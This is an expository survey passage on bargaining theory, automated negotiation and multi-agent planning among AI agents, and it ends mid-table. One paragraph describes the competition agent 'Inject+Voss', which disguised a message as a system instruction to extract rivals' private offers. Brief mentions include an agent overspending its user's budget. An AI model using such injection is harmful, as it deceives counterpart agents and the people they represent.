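He proved that only one rule meets all four: choose the agreement with the largest product of the two agents' gains over their fallbacks.

Suppose that A's fallback is worth 40 points and B's is worth 0, and that A gets the whole dock plus *n* chargers. A's gain is 60 + 5*n* − 40, or 20 + 5*n*, and B's gain is 80 − 10*n*. The product of the gains is 1,600 with no chargers for A, 1,750 with one, 1,800 with two and 1,750 with three, so under Nash's rule A gets the dock and two chargers. If A's fallback were also worth 0, the product would be largest with no chargers for A. Having the rented space to fall back on therefore gets A 10 more points and leaves B with 20 fewer, even though A never uses the space.

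The example also shows why the conditions lead to a product. If A gets two chargers, A gains 30 points and B gains 60. Since units don't matter, we can measure A's gain in units of 30 points and B's in units of 60, so that each agent gains 1. On this scale, the agents' gains add up to at most 2 under any possible agreement. Suppose there were a larger problem in which every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less was available. The agents' positions in that problem would be identical, so efficiency and equal treatment would require a gain of 1 each. The real problem has fewer options but still includes that one, so by the last condition the choice is the same.

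Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to this last condition in 1975 because, under Nash's rule, an agent can end up with less when the range of possible agreements expands in its favour. Their rule gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. If both fallbacks are worth 0, each agent gets about 67 points, whereas Nash's rule gives A 60 and B 80. A developer who wants agents to reach a "fair" agreement has to choose between such rules.

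### Rubinstein's alternating offers

In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein modelled the haggling that Nash had left out. Two agents, A and B, divide something worth 1. A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or waits a round and makes its own proposal. They take turns proposing, with no deadline. Each round of delay multiplies A's payoff by a discount factor *d*₁ and B's by *d*₂, both less than 1. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values 1 in the next round as much as 0.9 now, so a higher factor means more patience.

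Let *x* be the share that A keeps when A proposes, and *y* the share that B keeps when B proposes. If B rejects A's offer, it can get *y* one round later, which is worth *d*₂*y* to it now. A has no reason to offer more than that, and B has no reason to accept less. The same reasoning applies when B proposes, so:

1 − *x* = *d*₂*y*

1 − *y* = *d*₁*x*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 1 − *d*₂(1 − *d*₁*x*), and therefore:

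*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, A gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526, and B accepts the remaining 0.474 at once. Patience matters more than going first. If B's factor falls to 0.8, A gets 0.714. If A's falls to 0.8 instead, A gets 0.357, even though it still proposes first. As both agents become equally and almost perfectly patient, the split approaches one half each, which is also Nash's solution to this problem.

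The result depends on ruling out empty threats. B could threaten to reject anything below 0.9, and if A believed the threat and gave in, that would also be an equilibrium. But B would not carry out the threat if A offered 0.474, because rejecting the offer would gain it nothing. Rubinstein proved that only one division is an equilibrium if each agent must act in its own interest at every step.

### The cost of private information

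Rubinstein's agents agree in the first round because each knows how patient the other is. Real negotiators usually hide something, such as the lowest price they would take. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite considered a seller who privately knows what an item costs her and a buyer who privately knows what it is worth to him, where neither can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. They proved that no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, as long as both take part voluntarily and act in their own interest, and no outsider adds money.

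Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Both sides write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Each side misstates its figure to get a better price, much as the worker program exaggerated its need for server space. In the best-known equilibrium, a buyer who values the item at 0.60 bids 0.48, and a seller whose cost is 0.50 asks for 0.58. They don't trade, although both could have gained. Trades happen only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 above the seller's cost, and on average the pair gets 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better in this case.

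More intelligent agents would face the same limit. Agents that could prove their true values to each other might escape it, but they would need a reason to reveal those values.

### How an automated negotiator works

Researchers have built negotiating programs since the 1980s, when, according to *Bio-Inspired Intelligent Systems*, they treated negotiation as a form of distributed problem solving. *Agent-based persuasion model with concessions dependent on emotion and time beliefs* divides the research into the rules of the exchange (the protocol), the issues to settle, and the model an agent uses to make concessions. The research has focused mainly on concessions.

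Imagine that agent A has ten rounds to settle the use of the depot. The protocol lets the two agents take turns making complete offers that cover both issues. A's concession schedule sets the score it demands in each round. It starts at 100 and falls to its fallback of 40 by the deadline, for example by this formula, where *t* is the round:

target = 100 − 60 × (*t*/10)^*k*

If *k* is 1, A concedes steadily and demands 70 points in round 5. If *k* is 5, A still demands 98 in that round and makes most of its concessions at the end. If *k* is 0.2, A has already lowered its demand to 48 by then.

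Many offers can meet the same target, so A also needs a model of its opponent. Suppose B has asked for all eight chargers in every offer but has varied its demand for dock hours. A can infer that B values the chargers more. A would score 70 if it took five dock hours and all eight chargers, but B would score only 10. A would also score 70 if it took all the dock hours and two chargers, and B would then score 60. B is much more likely to accept the second offer.

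Finally, A needs a rule for accepting offers. A common one is to accept if B's latest offer is at least as good for A as the offer A was about to make.

An agent that concedes slowly may get a better agreement, but it may run out of time. *An opponent model for agent-based shared decision-making via a genetic algorithm* compared four agents in negotiations over five issues. With the shortest deadline, ten rounds, the competitive version of the paper's own agent used every round and ended with an average joint satisfaction of zero. With a deadline of 15 rounds, it had the highest joint satisfaction of the four.

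### Cicero

Programs of this kind exchange structured offers but can't explain, persuade or make promises in words. Cicero, which Meta researchers presented in *Science* in November 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary English. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. The players talk in private, then write down their moves and reveal them simultaneously. They need allies to make progress, but their promises aren't binding. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), which describes different agents for the same game, notes that most earlier work on games dealt with contests between two opponents, where alliances are impossible.

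Cicero combined a planner with a language model. A model trained on human games first predicted each player's likely moves from the board and the conversation so far. The planner then looked for moves that would do well against those predictions, but it also favoured moves a human might make, because a partner may not cooperate with an ally whose moves are hard to understand. It produced an "intent", a set of moves for Cicero and for the player it was addressing. If Cicero played France and wanted England's help against Germany, the intent might have been for the French army to enter Munich with English support.

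A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on messages from about 40,000 games, then wrote a message to fit the intent. Separate filters blocked messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or gave away too much. When a reply arrived, Cicero updated its predictions and planned again.

Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. It played against 82 people, with five minutes for each negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

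Cicero's score alone doesn't show how much its messages contributed. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games with people and concluded in 2024 that Cicero won mostly through strategy and that its persuasion was limited. Its messages also weren't commitments. Its designers had it write messages that matched its current plan, but it could change the plan before the moves were due.

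### Does manner matter to a machine?

Language-model agents from 2025 and 2026 mostly bargain without a separate planner. *Agentic markets* (2026) warns that they may not play equilibrium strategies and that their performance depends strongly on their instructions and surroundings. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what these agents will do, since bargaining theory can only show what is possible.

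The largest of these experiments was a competition that researchers at MIT held in February 2025. Entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which all ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Every agent negotiated with every other agent in three scenarios. In one, the sale of a chair, they negotiated only the price. The other two, a rental contract and a job offer, allowed log-rolling. Vaccaro and colleagues first analysed about 120,000 negotiations between agents from 253 entrants. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the later journal version, gives the total as more than 180,000.

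Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Agents with warm instructions reached agreement more often, which earned them more points overall in the two scenarios with several issues. But when a negotiation ended in agreement, warm agents earned fewer points than colder ones, while dominant agents earned more. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose instructions told it to win by ruthless tactics, had trouble earning points because others kept walking away.

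These are correlations, since entrants chose their own instructions and warm ones may have differed in other ways. All the agents also ran on one model, and another model might be less ready to walk away from a rude counterpart. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, a member of the team, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may put up with rudeness.

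The overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before every negotiation. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. Another agent, Inject+Voss, got private information from its counterparts by sending a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked them to list three offers, from their opening bid to their best and final one, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. Many complied. Inject+Voss claimed more value than any other agent, but it ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left on its counterparts, so it did not win overall.

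### Does the better model get the better price?

The MIT competition varied the instructions and kept the model the same, while Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) varied the model. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees had Claude agents trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each employee about what to buy and sell and how to bargain. The agents then negotiated in the company's chat system, each with $100 to spend, without consulting the people they represented. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose trades the employees later carried out.

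Anthropic ran three more markets in parallel for comparison. In two of the four markets, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Across items that sold at least twice, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizeable compared with the median price of $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same buyer and seller.

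The employees hardly noticed the difference between the two models, rating the fairness of their deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of a sale or the prices it got, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. This does not contradict the MIT result, because the MIT entrants designed their instructions to win, while Anthropic's came from interviews of less than ten minutes. Anthropic's sample of 69 volunteers from one company was also too small to rule out a modest effect.

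*The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that buyers with weaker agents also lose out in retail price negotiations, but only by about 2%. Buyers can lose more when an agent ignores their limits. One agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user had hoped to spend $500. In Anthropic's market, an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

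### The pull of the first offer

When several sellers compete, a buyer's agent also has to decide how long to wait for a better offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions and received priced proposals. If a purchase met every requirement, the customer's score was a fixed value minus the price. If it didn't, the customer lost the money.

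When the market supplied the three best matches for each request, agents based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total score fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found.

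The agents also strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. In Rubinstein's model, the first proposer has an advantage because both sides lose by waiting, but here the scoring didn't penalise waiting. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses could gain more by replying faster than by improving what they sell. But their related test of search rankings used three identical businesses, and if the proposals here were just as alike, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. In that case, the acceptance rates show that agents don't wait to compare offers, but not how often they would miss a better one.

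### Where an agreement goes wrong

Agents that meet repeatedly could learn from a poor agreement and negotiate a better one. Yao and colleagues tested this with a four-round game in which agents bought materials from a common stock. The agents' purchases exceeded the supply in 16% of all rounds, and in 25% of the rounds where their projects conflicted most.

The agents recovered well from obvious failures. They almost never repeated a set of purchases that had exceeded the supply, and 83% of the rounds that followed such a failure earned points. They were worse at improving a mediocre agreement. In games where the projects stayed the same, pairs that had stayed within the supply but missed the best result made the same purchases in the next round 29% of the time. This happened most often when their projects were fully compatible, even though they could then have improved the result without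 conflict.

Some pairs settled for equal shares. In about one round in eight, both agents asked for the same amount of a shared material, and nearly half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result, as the even split of the depot did. When the best plan favoured one agent, the pair could have taken turns over the four rounds, but pairs did so consistently in only 2% of games with fixed projects. Other agents accepted a proposal before they knew enough to judge it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted 44% of explicit proposals about who should take what, compared with 21% for GPT-5 mini.

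Pairing different models helped when the projects conflicted. Claude and GPT-5 mini together earned 80% of the best possible reward, while two copies of GPT-5 mini earned 68% and two copies of Claude earned 64%. The researchers suggest that variety in the agents' behaviour helped them coordinate.

When Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini were given full details of each other's projects, they almost stopped misunderstanding each other, but their agreements improved only partly. Equal splits that missed the best result fell from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds, and joint reward rose from 80% to 85% of the best possible. But they reached the best result no more often than before, and the share of mediocre agreements that they repeated unchanged rose from 23% to 47%. With everything known at the start, they settled on a plan early and kept it. Yao and colleagues chose this pair as the weakest mixed pair under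 conflict, but by their own figures Qwen and Claude did worse, so the test was easier than intended.

In a further trial of only 12 games, the agents also learned how much each project was worth to their partner. They found the best joint result in 65% of rounds, the highest rate in the study, perhaps because they could now see which trades would benefit them both.

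## How do agents plan together when each sees only part of the situation?

Agents that have agreed on a goal still have to decide who does what, often while each sees different things. A warehouse robot doesn't know that its partner at the other end of the building has just found an aisle blocked. Researchers model such problems as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. In a Markov decision process, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the agents' actions. The process is partially observable if the agents can't see the state directly, and decentralised if each must act on its own observations.

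### The tiger problem

The usual small example comes from a 2003 paper by Ranjit Nair, Milind Tambe and colleagues, and *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) describes it in full. Two agents face two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and an escape route behind the other. At each step, each agent either opens a door or listens for the tiger, and the agents can't tell each other what they hear.

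| Component of a Dec-POMDP | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|
| Agents | A and B |
| States | Tiger on the left or on the right, equally likely at the start |
| Actions of each agent | Open left, open right, listen |
| Transition probabilities | The tiger stays put while both listen; opening a door restarts the problem with the tiger in a random place |
| Observations and their probabilities | After both listen, each hears the tiger on the left or right, and each has a separate 15% chance of hearing it on the wrong side |
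| Reward, the same for all agents | See the next table |
| Horizon, the number of steps | Two or three in the examples below |

In the standard version, these are the rewards for a single step:

| What the agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the escape door | 20 |
| One opens the escape door, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
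| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

A policy specifies what an agent will do after each sequence of sounds it might hear. A joint policy contains one policy for each agent, and solving the problem means finding the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

With two steps, both agents should clearly listen first. Suppose that each then opens the door away from the sound. Both choose correctly with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, both choose wrongly with probability 0.0225, and they open different doors with probability 0.255. The second step is then worth

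0.7225 × 20 + 0.0225 × (−50) + 0.255 × (−100) ≈ −12.2

If only one agent opens a door, the expected reward for that step is 0.85 × 9 + 0.15 × (−101) = −7.5. Listening again gives a reward of −2, so the best two-step plan is to listen both times, for a total of −4.

If the agents could compare what they heard, they would open a door when they agreed and listen again when they didn't. The second step would then be worth 12.8 points, and the total would be 10.8. Sharing the one sound each heard is therefore worth almost 15 points.

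A third step lets the agents do better without talking. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers agents that listen twice, then open the more promising door, guessing if the two sounds conflict. Each agent still picks the right door only 85% of the time, so with these rewards the total is −16.2. If an agent whose sounds conflict listens again instead of guessing, the total rises to 5.2, the best possible in three steps. The agents then open different doors only about 3% of the time. They both escape 52% of the time, and in another 37% of cases one opens the escape door while the other listens.

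Each agent's best action depends on what the other will do. If A has heard the tiger once, on the left, and is certain that B will open the right door, A should open it too, which is worth 9.5 on average. If B is going to listen, A should listen as well. But B's action depends on what B has heard, which A doesn't know, so A must consider every series of sounds B might have heard and what B would do after each under its policy. B's best policy also depends on A's.

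### Why the general problem is so hard

A planner could in principle compare all the joint policies, that is, every pairing of one agent's policy with the other's. In the two-step problem, each agent needs a first action and a second action for each of the two sounds, which gives each agent 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible policies. With three steps, each agent has 2,187, with four more than 14 million, and with five about 618 trillion. The number of digits roughly doubles with each step.

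No method can avoid this kind of growth in every case. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proved that Dec-POMDPs with a limited number of steps are NEXP-complete even for two agents. This means they are as hard as any problem in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, or time that multiplies with each addition to the problem. No algorithm can therefore solve all Dec-POMDPs in polynomial time, the usual standard for a manageable problem. Any exact method will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, growing as the number of policies does in the tiger problem. Exact methods need only exponential time for one agent with a partial view, and polynomial time is enough for one that sees everything.

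The proof uses a game in which the environment picks two positions on an enormous grid and shows one to each agent. Without communicating, each agent must name a type of tile for its position. The pair loses a point if the answers break the rules about which tiles may lie side by side, or if the agents get the same position and give different answers. A single agent that saw both positions would only need to name two tiles that fit. Two agents can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed in advance on a consistent pattern for the whole grid, and deciding whether such a pattern exists is a known NEXP-complete problem.

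Bernstein and colleagues also showed that, with three or more agents, the problem remains as hard even when their combined observations would reveal the exact state, so the difficulty does not come only from facts that nobody knows. These results concern the worst case, and many particular problems are much easier.

### Planning centrally and acting separately

A single planner can work out all the policies beforehand and give each agent its own. The agents then act without communicating, and each can rely on the others' policies. Planners also use shortcuts to reduce the number of policies they have to consider. The method in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) merges histories that give an agent the same information. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent learns the same thing from hearing the tiger on the left and then the right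 as from hearing it on the right and then the left. When some agents are interchangeable, the method in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) counts how many agents follow each policy without tracking which ones do.

A similar approach in machine learning trains the agents with a centralised critic, a network that receives information from all of them and evaluates their actions. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each agent acts only on its own observations. Both approaches depend on the planner or the training having covered the situations that later arise.

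### Announcing tasks and taking bids

If tasks arise unpredictably, agents can divide them up as they go. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, proposed that they do this by negotiation, and demonstrated the method on a problem in distributed sensing. It addresses what he called the connection problem, in which agents with work to hand out must find idle agents that can do it. The protocol has four steps:

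1. An agent with a task becomes its manager and announces it. The announcement describes the task, the abilities it requires, the information a bid should contain and the deadline for bids.
2. Each agent that can do the task compares it with any others on offer and decides whether to bid.
3. The manager compares the bids and awards the task to one agent, the contractor.
4. The contractor does the work and reports the result. It may also split the task and announce the parts, becoming a manager itself.

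In *Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (1980), Smith describes this way of assigning tasks as mutual selection, because the contractor chooses among tasks and the manager chooses among contractors. Neither agent needs to know everything the other knows. For example, a warehouse robot can bid "four minutes" for a task without reporting the position, battery level and blocked aisle behind its estimate.

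Choices that are sensible one at a time can add up to a poor plan. Suppose robot X can do an urgent job in 3 minutes and robot Y in 4, so X gets it. Another urgent job then comes up, which X could do in 3 minutes and Y in 10. X is busy, so Y takes it, and the two jobs use 13 minutes of robot time. Swapping the jobs would have taken only 7. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser extended the protocol to let a contractor withdraw if it pays a penalty set in advance. If the penalty equals the one minute lost by giving Y the first job, X will switch only if taking the second job saves more than that minute.

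### Plans with parts still missing

A contract works best when the manager can describe the task, but teams often have to start before anyone has worked out the details. In 1996 the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus described how a group can share an incomplete plan, in a theory called SharedPlans. Two robots jointly committed to moving a table could still pull it toward different doors, so SharedPlans adds a recipe, a set of steps that the agents mutually believe will achieve the goal. The plan is complete when the recipe is settled and every step has an agent or subgroup that intends to do it and knows how. Until then the plan is partial, and the agents are also committed to filling in what is missing.

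Suppose two robots have to clear a flooded storeroom. They agree that A will pump out the water and B will carry out the boxes, but they haven't yet decided where the boxes will go. They can start anyway, as long as both know they still have to choose a place. A doesn't need to know the order in which B will take the boxes, only that B has a way of doing the job.

Grosz and Kraus also distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. B intends to carry the boxes and intends that A's pumping succeed. B therefore has a reason not to put a box on A's hose, although neither robot's assigned task mentions the hose. Tambe's STEAM, the system for teams of artificial helicopter pilots, drew on SharedPlans as well as joint commitments.

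### How language-model teams divide their work

Teams of language-model agents use written instructions in place of formal policies, but their designers face the same choices about who decides and who sees what. In one common arrangement, an orchestrator divides the task among workers and assembles their results. In another, peers exchange messages until they settle on an answer. In a pipeline, each agent completes one stage, such as designing, programming or testing, and passes its work on. Agents can also coordinate through a shared workspace, such as a folder of files they can all read and change, as programs did in earlier "blackboard" systems. Many systems combine these arrangements.

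Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent, or orchestrator, that directs a group of workers. The lead agent plans how to research a question and saves the plan to memory, because it may lose earlier text if the work grows too long. It usually starts three to five workers, which search the web in parallel and each send back a condensed result. The lead agent then decides whether more research is needed, and at the end another agent adds the citations.

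These workers don't bid for tasks as Smith's contractors do, so the division of work depends on the lead agent's instructions. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One worker researched the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. One early version started 50 workers for a simple question. Anthropic found that each worker needed an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. The workers also couldn't coordinate, and the lead agent couldn't redirect them while they were searching.

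### When does a team beat one agent?

Anthropic reports that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's own research test. For example, the team found the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

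The team also used more computing. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens. Anthropic reports that, compared with an ordinary chat, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens and a team about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. Its result therefore doesn't show that a team would beat a single agent that used the same number of tokens.

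Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a more general version of this objection from Ao and colleagues. If a team also has more tools or more text than the single agent, nobody can tell whether dividing the work produced the gain. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore gave five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 the same tools and information and had them forecast 100 prediction-market questions without web search. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two arrangements, though the sample may have been too small to detect modest differences.

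*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest controlled comparison. The researchers work at Google and MIT, so the study isn't independent of the AI companies, but it covers models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They tested nine models, alone and in four kinds of team, on six benchmarks, with the same tools and instructions and matched computing budgets. The table shows the average success rate of one agent and the relative change with two kinds of team. The independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.

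| Task | One agent | Orchestrator and workers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

Peers that debated and reached a consensus did best on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

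The financial tasks gained most because agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations separately before the orchestrator combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which everyone could already see, to another, so only the third had necessary work. One agent could see everything it needed for this task, so splitting it up created the problem of partial views.

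Coordination also takes up part of the budget. A single agent averaged about 7 rounds of reasoning, compared with 28 for a team with an orchestrator and 44 for a hybrid team, whose workers also talked to one another. When the budget is fixed, more rounds means each one has to be shorter. Kim and colleagues used error categories that build on the MAST taxonomy of team failures, and found coordination failure rates of 12.4% in hybrid teams and 1.8% in teams with only an orchestrator.

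They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on token use, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule that adding agents doesn't help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work, although each combination covered only 20 tasks. It fits the office tasks less well, because peer agents did slightly better there than a single agent, which succeeded 63% of the time. The effect behind the rule was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The rule is a reasonable first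 guess, but not an established limit. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the average budget of 4,800 tokens per attempt was far smaller than a long project's.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on the failures of language-model agents, likewise concludes that the overhead of coordination frequently erases the benefit, but only two of those papers were mainly about coordination. The review also describes a test of ten agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved the results, partly because the agents couldn't tell which of their attempts had succeeded. So the extra tokens a team uses may be wasted if nothing checks its work.

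### How large, and who should lead?

Researchers don't agree on the best team size. Kim and colleagues argue that a fixed budget leaves each agent too little reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four agents, yet in their trial of team sizes Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents, although total token use kept rising as the teams grew.

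Kim and colleagues also tested which role benefits most from the strongest model. In their web research tasks, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator beat teams with the opposite arrangement in all three model families. Anthropic's research system uses the stronger model as its lead agent. That may still be right, because its lead agent plans open-ended research and can use far more tokens.

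### Large coding projects

In early 2026 two companies tried much larger teams of agents on software projects. Each company was describing its own product, and neither compared its team with a single agent on the same budget. Their accounts therefore show what a team can build, but not how much using a team helped.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic, describes how 16 agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. No central agent assigned the work. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and any other agent that tried to claim the same task had to pick a different one. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they had written 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, the core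 of the operating system. The compiler still relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. The agents could then find different bugs in different files and work in parallel again.

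Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, tried a similar arrangement with less success. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor's agents began as equals that claimed tasks in one shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and some held the lock too long or failed to release it, so twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard problems.

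Cursor then divided the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents, powered by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, spent nearly a week writing a web browser of more than a million lines. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that Cursor's chief executive said the browser "kind of works", but describes it as buggy and incomplete and notes that such projects can be expensive.

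Carlini's agents were also equals that used locks, so a lack of hierarchy probably doesn't explain Cursor's early trouble by itself. One likely difference is that each of Carlini's locks covered a single task, so an agent that found a task taken could move on without waiting. A large set of tests also showed all his agents what remained to be done, which gave them some of the direction that Cursor's agents later got from planners.

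## How do agents learn from the beliefs and updates that others share?

Agents that divide up a job learn different things while doing it. A warehouse robot that has worked the north aisles for a week knows which ones tend to get blocked, and the other robots would do better if they knew too. The robot could share a belief, such as "aisle 4 has a one-in-three chance of being clear". It could also share more of what it has learned by sending the adjusted settings of its neural network or a page of notes.

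### The agreement theorem

Suppose two agents start with the same probability for every possible state of the world, which economists call a common prior. They then observe different things and use Bayes' rule to update to new probabilities, called posteriors. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if the agents' posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the agents have quite different evidence and reveal none of it.

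The proof is short. If the agents' posteriors for an event are common knowledge, there is a set of states that contains the true one, and both agents can always tell whether the true state lies in it. Agent 1's possible observations divide this set into parts. Agent 1 must have the same posterior in every part, say 1/3, because otherwise its posterior would not be common knowledge. The event therefore has probability 1/3 in the whole set. Agent 2's observations divide the set differently, but by the same argument agent 2's posterior also equals the event's probability in the whole set, which is 1/3.

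The theorem assumes that the agents have a common prior, calculate correctly, believe each other and know what the other might have observed. Their posteriors must also be common knowledge, which requires more than each knowing the other's. In Aumann's counterexample, the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, the event is that it is 1 or 4, and the true state is 1. Agent 1 learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, so its posterior is 1/2 either way. Agent 2 learns only that the state isn't 4, so its posterior is 1/3. Each can work out the other's posterior, but they still disagree. The posteriors are not common knowledge because, for all agent 2 knows, the state is 3, and agent 1 would then be unable to tell whether agent 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1.

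The agreement theorem assumes common knowledge, but Halpern and Moses concluded that, strictly speaking, nothing new can become common knowledge in a practical computer network. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) shows that agents who come close to common knowledge can still disagree only by a limited amount, and extends the result to noisy channels. Falling just short of common knowledge can affect actions more than beliefs. In Rubinstein's electronic mail game, it was enough to stop the generals from attacking at all.

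Critics have attacked the assumption of a common prior more than any other. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, though he thought they might suspect each other of bias. Two copies of one language model with the same instructions probably come closer to a common prior than two people do, but they may not update by Bayes' rule.

### A conversation that ends in agreement

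Agents can make their posteriors common knowledge by announcing them in turn and updating after each announcement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that this always ends in agreement if the number of possible states is finite. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives an example with nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, in which the agents announce their probabilities that the state is 3 or 4. Agent 1 learns which of {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true state. Agent 2 learns which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it.

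The true state is 1. Agent 1 therefore knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and its posterior is 1/3. Agent 2 knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and its posterior is 1/2. Liang has them announce simultaneously, but the reasoning is easier to follow if they take turns:

| Turn | Announcement | States that it publicly rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where agent 1 would have said 0 |
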